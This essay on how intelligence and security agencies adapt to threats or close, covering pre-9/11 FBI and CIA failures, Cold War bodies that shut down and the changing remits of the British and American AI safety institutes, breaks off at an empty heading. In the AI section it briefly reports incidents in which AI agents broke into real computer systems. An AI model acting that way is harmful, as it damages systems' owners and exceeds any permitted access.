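Agencies found it much easier to name a threat than to reorganise to meet it. On 11 September 2001, about 6 percent of the FBI's staff worked on counterterrorism, and new agents spent less time on counterterrorism training than on holiday. Weeks earlier, a secret internal review had given all 56 of the bureau's American field offices failing grades on counterterrorism. At the CIA, the director, George Tenet, had tried and failed to make the Counterterrorist Center much larger, and only five analysts were assigned to bin Laden.

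That last number is easy to misread because it leaves out the officers who recruited informants. Tenet told the 9/11 Commission in *Written Statement for the Record of the Director of Central Intelligence* (2004) that the CIA had been running more than 70 sources and sub-sources against terrorists, 25 of them inside Afghanistan, where al-Qaeda had its camps. He said the number of agents had grown by more than half since 1999. The FBI's director, Louis Freeh, also testified that he had tripled his counterterrorism budget between 1993 and 2001.

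Zegart accepted that the agencies had changed, but argued that they had not adapted. She defined adaptation as a large change, or many small ones, that leaves an organisation better suited to its surroundings. If an agency doubles its effort while the danger grows fourfold, it has changed but fallen further behind. MI5 had shifted its staff much faster, with IRA bombs going off in London.

Her best example is the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, who helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon. In January 2000 the CIA watched him attend an al-Qaeda meeting in Malaysia. It learned his full name, his passport number and that he had a multiple-entry visa for the United States. But it did not ask the State Department to put him on the watch list, which would have kept him out of the country, until 23 August 2001, 19 days before the attacks. By then he was living in the United States under his own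 name. According to Zegart's Hoover Institution article, *American Spies Are Fighting the Last War, Again*, more than 50 CIA officials had access to the information. When the FBI finally heard about him, it classed the search as routine and gave it to an agent who had just finished his first year.

Zegart traced failures like this one to three causes:

- *Culture.* Employees resisted new tasks and technology. A CIA employee told investigators that it was "not incumbent" even on the bin Laden unit to put people like al-Mihdhar on the watch list. Some FBI agents kept case files in shoeboxes, and one official summed up the bureau's attitude to computers as "real men don't type".
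- *Promotion incentives.* Officials got ahead by staying inside their own agencies. Tenet ordered that nobody should reach the senior ranks without a tour of duty in another intelligence agency, but every agency ignored him, including his own. When they did lend people, they often lent mediocre ones.
- *Structure.* Forty-six agencies shared the work on counterterrorism without a common strategy or budget. Tenet controlled less than a fifth of the intelligence budget. The FBI apparently never received his declaration of war.

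Officials had known about many of these weaknesses for years. Zegart argued that nobody fixed them because employees were attached to familiar routines, politicians and officials acted in their own interest, and the system of government lets many people block a law. The defence secretary, for example, controlled most of the intelligence budget and would have lost power if Congress had given Tenet more. The FBI agents and CIA officers she describes resemble the conservers in Anthony Downs's theory, who dislike change, more than the budget-seekers in William Niskanen's.

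### What happened to 340 recommendations

Zegart looked at what reformers had asked for before the attacks to show that officials already knew about the problems. She started with 14 studies listed by congressional investigators. She dropped seven because they were classified, came out after the attacks or dealt with a single agency outside her subject, and added five found through interviews and a reference book. The 12 unclassified studies, from 1991 to 2001, included the Aspin-Brown report, two think-tank reports on reorganising intelligence and the FBI's own strategic plan.

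These studies contained 559 recommendations. Zegart removed 20 that proposed no practical step or dealt only with saving money. Between June 2003 and January 2005, she and her assistants checked whether each of the others had been carried out by examining government documents and asking people who had worked on the studies or in the agencies. She required at least two sources for each recommendation and recorded the more favourable answer if they disagreed. She dropped another 25 that three sources could not settle. That left 514, of which 340 concerned the intelligence agencies.

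| Result by September 2001 | Recommendations | Share of the 340 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully implemented | 35 | 10% |
| Partly implemented | 30 | 9% |
| Implemented to an unknown extent | 7 | 2% |
| No action | 268 | 79% |

Most of the recommendations addressed four problems: staffing and information sharing, poor coordination between agencies, unclear priorities, and too few human sources. The official inquiries after the attacks found the same weaknesses. Even some of the 35 successes were modest, because those recommendations had only called for more study of a problem.

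The count is good evidence that the agencies resisted reform, but weaker evidence that they neglected terrorism. Two-thirds of the 340 recommendations came from studies of intelligence in general. More than a third came from just two documents, a study by the staff of a House committee (74) and the FBI's plan (54). A minor change in personnel rules also counts as much as a new system for sharing information. Without knowing how often governments follow such advice on other subjects, it is hard to say whether 10 percent is unusually low. Zegart first planned to compare how well different agencies adapted, but the officials she asked said none had done particularly well.

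The later inquiries are not fully independent confirmation either. Congressional investigators compiled the list from which Zegart began, so they had read the earlier studies and may have looked for the problems those studies described. But her scoring favoured the agencies, and the al-Mihdhar case does not depend on the count. In *Erik Dahl reviews Amy Zegart, Spying Blind* (2022), Dahl called the book still the most comprehensive academic study of the intelligence failures, but noted that some experts did not accept organisation as the main explanation.

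### Would reform have stopped the attacks?

Zegart wrote that no one will ever know whether the government could have prevented the attacks. Joshua Rovner and Austin Long, two specialists in security policy, doubted that reform would have made much difference. In an exchange of letters about an earlier article of hers, *How Intelligent Is Intelligence Reform?* (Zegart, Rovner and Long, 2006), they objected that she assumed a new threat requires a new organisation and preferred central control whatever the circumstances. In their view the agencies had given accurate strategic warning, identifying the enemy and its intentions, and good tactical warning that an attack was coming. They called September 11 a "national failure" because the country had not acted on these warnings.

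Rovner and Long (2015), in *Did the New Spooks on the Block Really Fix U.S. Intelligence?*, attributed al-Qaeda's later losses to a change in policy, since politicians who had been cautious before the attacks were now willing to spend lives and money to destroy the group. Congress also created a Director of National Intelligence to coordinate the agencies, but the office did not open until April 2005, when most of al-Qaeda's leaders were already dead, in prison or on the run.

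Rovner and Long's argument explains well why the United States left al-Qaeda's camps in Afghanistan largely alone before 2001, which was a decision for presidents, but it does not explain al-Mihdhar's visa. The CIA could have sent his name to the State Department in January 2000 without a new policy or a larger budget. They attribute such lapses to human error, but when dozens of people have the same information and none passes it on, the organisation has probably not taught them that doing so is their job.

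High-level attention did not always help, either. In December 1999 President Clinton's national security adviser met senior officials every day for a month to prevent attacks around the millennium. The man who planned to bomb Los Angeles airport was caught because Diana Dean, a customs inspector at a ferry port in Washington State, noticed him fidgeting. She had received no special alert, and later said that her training and experience had made her suspicious.

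Pillar defended the agencies as an insider. He considered their work on terrorism a strategic success, because the CIA had singled out bin Laden long before most people had heard of him, but a tactical failure, because it had not uncovered the 9/11 plot. He thought terrorists' most secret plans would always be among the hardest to discover. He also rejected the 9/11 Commission's complaint about a "failure of imagination", since terrorists had already tried to use airliners as weapons. On communication between agencies, he pointed out that a senior FBI agent had worked in the office next to his. He argued that officers overlooked names because they had too much to read. In *Unintelligent Design*, published in The National Interest, he wrote that new procedures would not have helped because adequate ones already existed.

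There is some support for this. The CIA had issued general guidance on the watch list in December 1999, a month before the Malaysia meeting. But the congressional inquiry found no regular training or consistent standard, and the employee who thought the task was "not incumbent" on the bin Laden unit did not blame a heavy workload. Pillar was also judging a centre he had helped to run. Roger George, a former colleague who reviewed Pillar's 2011 book in the CIA's journal, found it unsatisfying that Pillar said almost nothing about what senior managers might have done differently (George, *In Defense of Irrelevance*).

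Tenet admitted mistakes, including the delay over al-Mihdhar, but stressed that the agencies had lost about a quarter of their people to cuts. The agencies had also lost billions of dollars of investment, and they still had to watch China, North Korea, the Balkans, and India and Pakistan. The losses were real, and in 1995 only 25 trainees became clandestine officers at the CIA. Yet even after the cuts, intelligence spending was well above its 1980 level. The FBI is a better test of Tenet's explanation, because its staff grew during the 1990s and it still assigned only a small share of them to counterterrorism.

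### Useful and neglected

Direct spending on counterterrorism roughly quintupled during the 1990s, while most intelligence budgets were tight. The director of the Counterterrorist Center called it "the entity not to be cut". Terrorism was therefore a useful mission for the agencies, and someone who looked only at which programmes grew might conclude that they had found the enemy they needed.

The CIA's handling of the money complicates that conclusion. According to Courthouse News, the CIA Office of Inspector General's *OIG Report on CIA Accountability With Respect to the 9/11 Attacks* (2005) found that Tenet had used his authority six times in five years to move money from other agencies to the CIA. One of these transfers helped pay for a terrorism-related programme in the Middle East, but none supported work against bin Laden or al-Qaeda. CIA officials had also moved money out of counterterrorism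 to cover other costs, including internal charges known as corporate "taxes".

The government blacked out the amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much this mattered. The CIA's leaders also disputed the inspector general's judgement. Voice of America reported in 2007 that the inspector general held Tenet responsible for the lack of a strategic plan, but Tenet had told the 9/11 Commission that he adopted one in 1999, called "The Plan". Michael Hayden, the CIA's director in 2007, refused to begin the disciplinary process the inspector general had recommended. Pillar accused the inspector general's office of playing politics, because it had assessed the Counterterrorist Center favourably shortly before the attacks. George replied that routine audits usually examine management, not the quality of analysis.

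If the inspector general was right, terrorism was both a convenient threat and a neglected one. It helped the CIA ask for money, but managers spent some of that money on other needs. Niskanen's budget-seeking official would have no particular reason to spend the money on the threat that justified it.

### After September 2001

The Federation of American Scientists' *Trends in Intelligence Spending, and More from CRS* (2013) quotes a Congressional Research Service estimate that intelligence spending roughly doubled in real terms after the attacks. By about 2010 it was almost twice its level at the end of the Cold War. Zegart wrote for the Hoover Institution that the government had also combined 22 agencies and 200,000 employees in a new Department of Homeland Security and opened more than 70 regional, state and local centres for sharing terrorism information.

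Money and urgency did not solve every problem. The FBI's first attempt to replace its paper case files cost $170 million and did not work. Pillar recalled that a CIA manager asked him for advice after most of the manager's staff were moved to terrorism from an entirely different subject. The new arrivals began "tripping over each other", and the subjects they had left received less attention.

John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, thought the country was now making the opposite mistake. In his 2006 book *Overblown*, he argued that politicians and a "terrorism industry" of officials, experts and contractors had exaggerated the danger. He calculated that international terrorism had killed about as many Americans since the late 1960s as lightning, even counting the victims of September 2001. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), he and the engineer Mark Stewart estimated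 that the United States was spending an extra $75 billion a year on domestic security. They concluded that this spending would have to prevent more than 1,600 attacks a year like the car bombing attempted in Times Square in 2010 to justify its cost.

Mueller's calculation usefully shows that not all spending on a real threat is worthwhile. But past deaths are a poor guide to a danger that produces a few very large attacks. Anyone who had used the same method in 2000 would have found fewer than 80 American deaths in eight years and concluded that al-Qaeda hardly mattered.

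Better evidence comes from comparing what officials claimed with what they knew about the enemy. Before September 2001, al-Qaeda had a safe base and training camps, its attacks were growing more ambitious, and the agencies assigned few people to it, even by their own leaders' standards. This was neglect, and would have been even if the hijackers had failed. By 2005 the group had lost its base and most of its leaders, yet intelligence spending was still climbing. It rose from $92.5 billion in 2007 to $110.5 billion in 2010, in 2025 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2024).

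The spending figures alone cannot prove that the threat was inflated, because they include money for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and the government does not publish how much it spent on counterterrorism. The lack of another attack on the scale of September 2001 is also ambiguous. The defences could have worked, or al-Qaeda could have lost the ability to mount one.

Iraq provides clearer evidence of threat inflation, though by politicians rather than intelligence agencies. Before the invasion of 2003, President George W. Bush's administration claimed that Saddam Hussein's government was allied with al-Qaeda. The CIA and other agencies found no credible evidence of an alliance. Pillar, then the senior intelligence analyst for the Middle East, wrote that the agencies held to this view under great pressure, and that supporters of the war set up a Pentagon unit to discredit their work.

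Elected leaders also succeeded in treating terrorism as a matter of survival, which Tenet could not do in 1998, when his declaration of war barely circulated outside the CIA. After 2001 the government held al-Qaeda suspects in secret prisons abroad and listened to some Americans' international calls without warrants. This closely fits the theory of securitization.

Intelligence spending fell by more than a fifth in real terms between 2010 and 2015, partly because of automatic cuts across the government. By 2023 it had recovered to within 6 percent of its 2010 level. By 2021 Zegart was warning that the agencies had become so good at fighting al-Qaeda that they were slow to turn to cyberattacks, China and new technology. An organisation that changes slowly tends to spend too little on a growing danger and too much on a shrinking one, even if nobody exaggerates the threat.

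## Which security bodies shrank or closed, and why?

The CIA, the FBI, MI5, the BND and NATO all outlived the Cold War, so their histories alone cannot show how likely survival was. Other security bodies closed in the 1990s, including the Warsaw Pact. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni (2018) complained in *Death of international organizations* that the large literature on NATO's survival hardly mentions alliances that broke up once the danger had passed. Without such cases, researchers cannot tell whether the survivors had anything the others lacked.

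### The Warsaw Pact and the Stasi

The Warsaw Pact's members dissolved it in 1991. A senior Soviet officer had always commanded its joint forces from Moscow, so it had no independent staff to argue for keeping it, and its officers returned to their national armies. Most of its central records stayed in Moscow, although Poland began to open its own copies in 2005. No organisation took over the Pact's work. By 2004 all the non-Soviet countries that had stayed in it to the end belonged to NATO.

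*The Death of Major International Organizations* (Dijkstra and Debre, 2022) attributes the Warsaw Pact's end to the collapse of the Soviet Union, its dominant member. This is broadly right, but the Pact ended months before the Soviet Union did. The decisive change came earlier, when Gorbachev stopped using force to control his allies. When Hungary tried to leave in 1956, Soviet troops invaded. NATO's members were free to leave and chose to stay. That difference probably matters more than Wallander's distinction between general and specific assets, because even a very adaptable command structure is no use to governments that want to leave.

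The Stasi, which had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, tried to survive. In November of that year, East Germany's new prime minister, Hans Modrow, renamed it the Office for National Security. In early December, citizens began to occupy its regional offices because they suspected officers were burning files. Modrow's cabinet then decided to replace the agency with two smaller services, one domestic and one foreign.

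At the end of December, somebody painted anti-Soviet slogans on the Soviet war memorial in Treptow, a district of East Berlin. Nobody established who painted them. The ruling party held a mass rally there against neo-Nazism on 3 January 1990 and argued that the country needed the new domestic service. There were neo-Nazis in East Germany, but opposition groups refused to accept a successor to the Stasi, and on 12 January Modrow gave up both services. Three days later a crowd broke into the Stasi's headquarters. This was one of the decade's most open attempts to save a security service by pointing to a new threat, and it failed within two weeks because the public distrusted the people making the argument.

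Most Stasi employees lost their jobs. The opposition let the foreign intelligence wing dissolve itself and destroy most of its records. The Stasi's surviving files, about 111 kilometres in all, went to a new federal authority, which from 1992 let people read what the Stasi had written about them. The authority hired some former Stasi officers because they understood the filing system. West Germany's intelligence services extended their work to the east after unification but did not take over the Stasi's staff.

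The Soviet KGB also lost the state it served, yet its main parts still exist in Russia under other names. Russia's leaders needed intelligence services and had no others. United Germany already had West Germany's services, so it could do without the Stasi much more easily.

### Closed by their own governments

The Dutch foreign intelligence service, the Inlichtingendienst Buitenland (IDB), had only a few dozen employees. Prime Minister Ruud Lubbers announced in 1992 that he would close it, and it shut on 1 January 1994. Its managers and staff had quarrelled for years, and ministries made little use of its reports. The end of the Cold War made closure less risky, though it did not create these problems.

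The Dutch military and domestic intelligence services took over some of the IDB's work. In 2002, eight years after the government closed the agency, a new law gave the IDB's former task of collecting intelligence abroad to the domestic service, renamed the AIVD. The AIVD also seems to have ended up with the IDB's archive.

Britain's Royal Observer Corps is a better example of a body that lost its purpose. About 10,500 members, nearly all volunteers, stood ready to go into small underground posts and report nuclear explosions and fallout to the United Kingdom Warning and Monitoring Organisation, which would have alerted the public. In July 1991 the Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, announced that most of the Corps would stand down, which it did that September. A few members worked at military headquarters until 1995. The warning organisation closed in 1992, and many of the posts went back to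 the farmers who owned the land.

The Corps had already changed its mission once, but that did not save it in 1991. Its members originally watched for enemy aircraft and took up nuclear reporting in the 1950s, when radar and fast jets had made spotters less useful. Britain still monitors radiation, but with a network of automatic instruments that the government began to install after the 1986 Chernobyl accident.

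CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was a group of 17 Western and allied countries that limited sales of advanced technology to communist states. It had worked from Paris since 1950 without a founding treaty. In November 1993 its members agreed to close it, and it ended on 31 March 1994. They now wanted to trade with Russia, and a committee built to keep technology from Moscow had become an embarrassment.

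CoCom's members kept their national controls while they negotiated a replacement. In December 1995, 28 countries, including Russia, agreed on what became the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has a small secretariat in Vienna. It covers conventional weapons and technology with both civilian and military uses. It is weaker than CoCom because its members exchange information but make their own export decisions, whereas any CoCom member could block another's sensitive exports.

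The US Congress merged two agencies into the State Department in 1999. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had about 250 employees, moved in April. The US Information Agency, which explained American policy to foreigners and had more than 6,000 employees, followed in October. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, had wanted since 1995 to abolish both agencies and the foreign aid agency, USAID. President Clinton resisted but agreed in 1997 to a compromise that spared USAID, which the Trump administration closed in 2025.

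Most of the two agencies' employees and records moved to the State Department along with their functions, but the Voice of America and other broadcasters went to a separate board. According to *Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, both agencies "lost their organizational identity". This loss had practical effects, and after September 2001 official reviews complained that the State Department had neglected the work of persuading foreign publics, which had been the Information Agency's whole job.

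### Two tasks with an end

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) opened in The Hague in 1997 to enforce a treaty that bans such weapons. Its inspectors watched governments destroy their declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The United States destroyed the last of these in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

The OPCW stayed open, although its staff had less personal reason than most to keep it open, because it limits most of them to about seven years' service. The treaty has no end date and had always given it other work, such as inspecting chemical factories. Governments had also used chemical weapons while stockpiles were being destroyed. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, declared its stockpile and handed it over, but investigators later found that its air force had used sarin and chlorine in further attacks. In 2025, after the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government,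 the OPCW thought that more than 100 Syrian sites might have links to chemical weapons.

The end of the OPCW's task was much less definite than it looked, because inspectors can check that a declared stockpile is gone but not that nobody has hidden another. The remaining work was in the OPCW's original mandate, so continuing it wasn't really goal succession.

The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion had a simpler job. Many older computers stored years as two digits, so on 1 January 2000 they might have treated the year as 1900 and failed. President Clinton created the council by executive order in February 1998 and chose John Koskinen, a former budget official, to lead it. It had members from more than 30 federal agencies and a small staff of its own. It opened a $50 million centre to collect reports of computer failures around the world.

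Little went wrong. The council watched for problems on 29 February, another date that might confuse computers. It published its final report in March and closed. Its members already had jobs in their own agencies. The monitoring centre could have taken on a new mission, such as defence against cyberattacks, but the government closed it too.

People still disagree about whether the repairs prevented a disaster or the danger was small to begin with, since some countries that spent much less also had few problems. The council could close without an answer because the date would have passed regardless of what it did.

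### How often do public bodies close?

Herbert Kaufman's 1976 book *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* found that 148 of 175 US federal agencies from 1923 still existed in 1973. David Lewis followed newer agencies and reached a very different result. Two studies have since counted closures among international organisations.

| Study | Bodies counted | What counted as an end | How many ended |
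|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 US agencies that existed in 1923, followed to 1973 | Its people no longer formed a continuous unit | 27 (15%) |
| Lewis | 426 US agencies created between 1946 and 1997 | Abolition with all its functions, or a new name, location and functions together | 251 (59%) |
| Eilstrup-Sangiovanni | 561 international bodies founded between 1815 and 2005, followed to 2015 | Dissolution, expiry, merger, replacement or ten years without activity | 218 (39%) |
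| Dijkstra and Debre | 534 international bodies since 1815 | Much the same, but leaving out bodies that continued under another name or inside another organisation | 140 (26%) |

Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, gave his result as 62 percent, but 251 of 426 is 59 percent, the figure reported in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. He argued that Kaufman had picked unusually durable agencies. Kaufman looked only at agencies in executive departments and missed any that opened after 1923 and closed before 1973. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, add that many of these agencies performed core functions of the state, and that Kaufman himself admitted his sample favoured continuity.

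The gap is even wider in annual terms. About 0.3 percent of Kaufman's agencies closed each year. Lewis recorded 251 closures in 6,550 years of agency life, or 3.8 percent a year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. Part of the difference comes from Lewis's definition of closure, which would count the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency as dead even though most of its staff kept their work. Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, reviewed later studies and put the average at about 1.5 percent a year. They warned that scholars still disagree about whether a change of name alone ends an organisation.

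An agency's age also affects its risk of closure. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, found that this risk peaks about five years after an American agency opens. The CIA was 44 when the Soviet Union dissolved, well past that peak.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that about 18 percent of international organisations ended in the 1990s, compared with 5 percent in the 1980s. Security organisations had the highest risk of ending, about 80 percent higher than economic ones. This difference is statistically significant only when she counts bodies that merged or had a successor as surviving, probably because security organisations tend to end completely, while technical ones more often hand their work to a new body.

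Size seems to protect international organisations. Dijkstra and Debre classed 153 of them as major because they had many members, strong powers such as a court, or at least 50 staff. Only 10 percent of these had ended, compared with 33 percent of the minor ones. NATO had thousands of staff, so its survival was typical of major organisations, and the Warsaw Pact's end was the exception. Scholars who found NATO's survival puzzling had started from a theory about alliances rather than from data on how often organisations end.

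### What made the difference?

Five explanations for closure seem plausible: the body's assets served only one purpose, a rival could absorb its work, it lost its sponsor, its task had an end that could be checked, or its term was fixed. Each fits some of the closures, but none easily accounts for every case.

| Possible cause | Closures that fit | Cases that do not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Single-purpose assets | Royal Observer Corps, Warsaw Pact | The Stasi and the IDB had skills that any government could use |
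| A rival able to absorb the work | IDB, the two American agencies | The State Department did not absorb the CIA, although Moynihan proposed it |
| Loss of the sponsor | Warsaw Pact, Stasi | The KGB's main parts survived |
| A task with a checkable end | Year 2000 council | The OPCW stayed open |
| A fixed term | Year 2000 council, in effect | The UN refugee agency began with a three-year term and still exists |

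Eilstrup-Sangiovanni wrote that bodies with a narrow purpose are less likely to survive, but her estimates of the effect of narrow scope are too uncertain to confirm this. After the First World War, 17 of the 19 technical organisations survived, and many of these had very narrow jobs, such as standardising postal rates. A narrow purpose seems to be dangerous mainly when the need for it can disappear, as it can when people stop expecting a nuclear attack. Postal bodies avoid this danger because people always send letters. An organisation that loses its single purpose can sometimes find another, as the polio charity did.

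Dijkstra and Debre attribute the end of the Western European Union, a European defence organisation, to competition from other bodies. In the mid-1990s some critics wanted it to replace NATO, but it closed in 2011 after the European Union had taken over most of its work. A rival that can absorb a body's work makes the body easier to close, but doesn't explain why a government would want to close it. The CIA and MI5 both survived the 1990s despite having rivals throughout the decade.

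Loss of the sponsor is the best-supported explanation. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that international organisations died most often around the world wars and other political upheavals, and her follow-up, *What Kills International Organizations?*, again identified outside shocks as a leading factor. In the United States, Lewis estimated that an agency's risk of being closed rises by about 67 percent under a president from a different party than the one in office when the agency opened, and roughly doubles when one party controls both the presidency and Congress.

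Even so, the mergers of 1999 happened under divided government, when agencies should be relatively safe. A Republican senator demanded them and a Democratic president agreed. This explanation is also nearly true by definition, since a public body closes when nobody with power wants to pay for it. It is most useful when the sponsor's change of mind has an independent cause, such as an election or a revolution.

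A body may be more likely to close when governments can check whether its task is done. Boin and colleagues studied 63 agencies that Congress and President Franklin Roosevelt created between 1933 and 1936 to fight the Depression. The eight that provided emergency relief lasted about 8 years on average, compared with 31 for the others. The International Refugee Organization had nearly 2,900 international staff in 1949, and Dijkstra and Debre write that it closed because states thought its job was largely done. Governments could not check this for most of the Cold War bodies, because they can decide that a danger has receded but cannot prove that it won't return.

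Lewis found that agencies designed to be temporary faced more than three and a half times the risk of closure that other agencies did. A deadline forces a decision about whether to keep a body, but the decision is often to keep it. Among Roosevelt's agencies, the 11 with a sunset clause, a legal provision that ends a body unless its sponsor renews it, still lasted nearly 22 years on average, compared with almost 30 for the others. Only 4 of the 218 defunct international organisations ended because their founding treaty expired, although few had an expiry date. The UN refugee agency, which took over much of the International Refugee Organization's work, was renewed repeatedly until the General Assembly removed its time limit in 2003.

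The closures described here are too few to separate these explanations. Five causes that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, several times the number of closures. The causes also overlap, since a narrow body is easier for a rival to absorb, and a body whose task has an end is more likely to be given a fixed term. The cases can rule out simple claims, such as that a general skill guarantees survival or that a finished task guarantees closure. The statistical studies are better for measuring risk, but Lewis did not estimate a separate rate for security agencies, and none of these studies measured how far the threat a body was founded to address had receded.

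The evidence is clearer that a body's work often continues after the body closes. Of the 218 international organisations that ended, 101 had formally passed some or all of their functions to a successor or merged with another body. Lewis also noted that when Congress closes an American agency, it usually transfers the agency's functions. Export controls, arms control, public diplomacy, Dutch foreign intelligence and British radiation monitoring all continued after the bodies responsible for them closed, though sometimes in a weaker form or after a gap of years. The Warsaw Pact's joint command and the Year 2000 council had no successors, because no government still wanted their work done.

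## How have AI safety institutes changed since governments' priorities shifted?

An *AI safety body* is a public organisation that assesses, monitors or restricts dangerous AI systems. The British and American governments each announced one in early November 2023, around the time of a summit on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England. Both still exist, but the British one has changed its name once and the American one twice.

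Britain's AI Safety Institute grew out of a government taskforce started that spring with £100 million. The launch announcement gave it a remit ranging from bias and misinformation to the unlikely but extreme case of humanity losing control of AI. Ministers promised to maintain the taskforce's yearly funding until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. The American institute belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's job was to produce standards and tests for the safety and security of AI models, and ways to identify AI-generated content.

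Both institutes then came under new governments. Labour took office in Britain in July 2024 and wanted AI to drive economic growth. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI on his first day. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Neither government claimed that AI had become less dangerous. The two institutes can therefore show how an AI safety body adapts to its sponsor, but not what it does when the threat it was created to address recedes.

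### Britain drops the word "safety"

In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He told Parliament that the new name better reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on" (Kyle 2025, *AI Security Institute*). His examples were AI that helps people develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He said the work did not focus on freedom of speech, bias or discrimination, which his department dealt with elsewhere.

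Kyle was roughly right about what the staff did, but not about what the government had first asked them to do. In May 2024 the institute published results for five unnamed models. It had tested their knowledge of chemistry, biology and hacking, their ability to act on their own, and how easily users could get around their safeguards. None of these tests covered bias, although the launch announcement had named it. The renaming therefore narrowed the institute's stated remit more than its actual work. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, fairly objected that ministers had explicitly cut bias out and could leave many harms to the public unaddressed.

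Kyle gave the institute one new task when he announced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. MI5 had needed an Act of Parliament to take on serious crime in 1996. Because the institute is a research organisation inside a government department, Kyle could create the team with a written statement, and a minister could cancel it just as easily.

Kyle also kept the most disputed part of the old remit, the risk from AI models themselves. He cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for the possibility that models could pose risks beyond those from people who misuse them. In March 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment (how to make AI systems do what people intend) and control (how to contain them if they do not) among its research subjects. Its first Frontier AI Trends Report described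 early signs of abilities linked to autonomy, but only in controlled experiments. According to the journalist Elizabeth Greenberg, no model the institute tested had behaved harmfully or spontaneously.

### The American institute becomes a standards centre

The American government changed its institute's remit much more. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new centre "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in its title. Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

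The second change of name had nothing to do with the centre's work. In September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported. CAISI became CAISSI, and officials replaced "AI" with "SI" in its list of tasks. The main tasks in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are to:

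- write security guidelines and help companies develop voluntary standards
- test models, under voluntary agreements with their developers, for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons
- compare American and foreign systems, and search adversaries' systems for back doors and malign influence
- guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and secure American dominance of international standards

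The list omits loss of control, which Kyle had been careful to mention. The centre could still study it, because the list also covers any capability that may threaten national security, but the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that officials can already measure.

The centre's task of opposing foreign rules conflicts with its testing. If it found a serious fault in an American model, the finding would give foreign governments a reason to regulate that model. An agency with both duties therefore has a motive to examine Chinese systems more closely than American ones, even if nobody tells it to.

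In 2026 the centre shifted its emphasis further towards helping people adopt AI. In February it began an initiative on standards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The first aim in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* was for people to adopt these agents widely and with confidence. In March, NIST (2026) gave its advisers five focus areas for CAISI. Two were about spreading American AI at home and abroad, one about tracking competition with China, and two about security.

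In 2026 NIST also renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium, which had brought together companies, universities and other groups in 2024. NIST now describes the consortium's focus as "AI innovation and adoption", with six task groups on measurement and evaluation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which links bodies in several countries, became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* credits CAISI with founding the network in November 2024, more than six months before CAISI existed under that name.

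### Staff, money and published tests

The British institute grew after changing its name, while the American one lost staff and kept roughly the same small budget. The recent British figures come from the annual report of the institute's parent department, DSIT (2026), and from HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). Most of the recent American figures come from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

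| | Before the change | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| British technical staff | About 30 in May 2024 | More than 100 |
| British funding | £100 million for the first taskforce | An additional £120 million, announced in October 2026 |
| British testing | Published results for five unnamed models in May 2024 | More than 30 models tested in total, and a first Trends Report |
| American staff | A small team with its own director | A "tiny" team, after departures, with no permanent director |
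| American funding | Up to $10 million in fiscal 2024 | $10 million a year |
| American published tests | Joint reports with Britain on one Anthropic and one OpenAI model in late 2024 | Reports on two Chinese models in 2026, then a halt |

ABC News put the American budget at about an eighth of the British one, which implies that Britain spends roughly $80 million a year. Britain's extra £120 million came 20 months after the renaming and followed a summer of incidents in which AI agents had broken into real computer systems. Alarm about those incidents probably did more to increase the budget than the new name did, even if ministers find "security" easier to fund than "safety".

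The American centre's leadership was unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed them within days. The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported. The head of NIST now runs the centre as acting director. Britain's institute had a milder disruption in September, when Jade Leung, who had helped to build it, gave up the full-time post of chief technology officer for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair.

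The two American reports from late 2024 covered American models, but in 2026 NIST published reports on two Chinese ones, DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in the summer. One would expect this change from an agency that has to promote American technology, but the reason may also be practical. Both Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and test them, whereas the centre sees unreleased American models only under agreements with their developers, who may not want the results published.

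### An abandoned mission or a narrower one?

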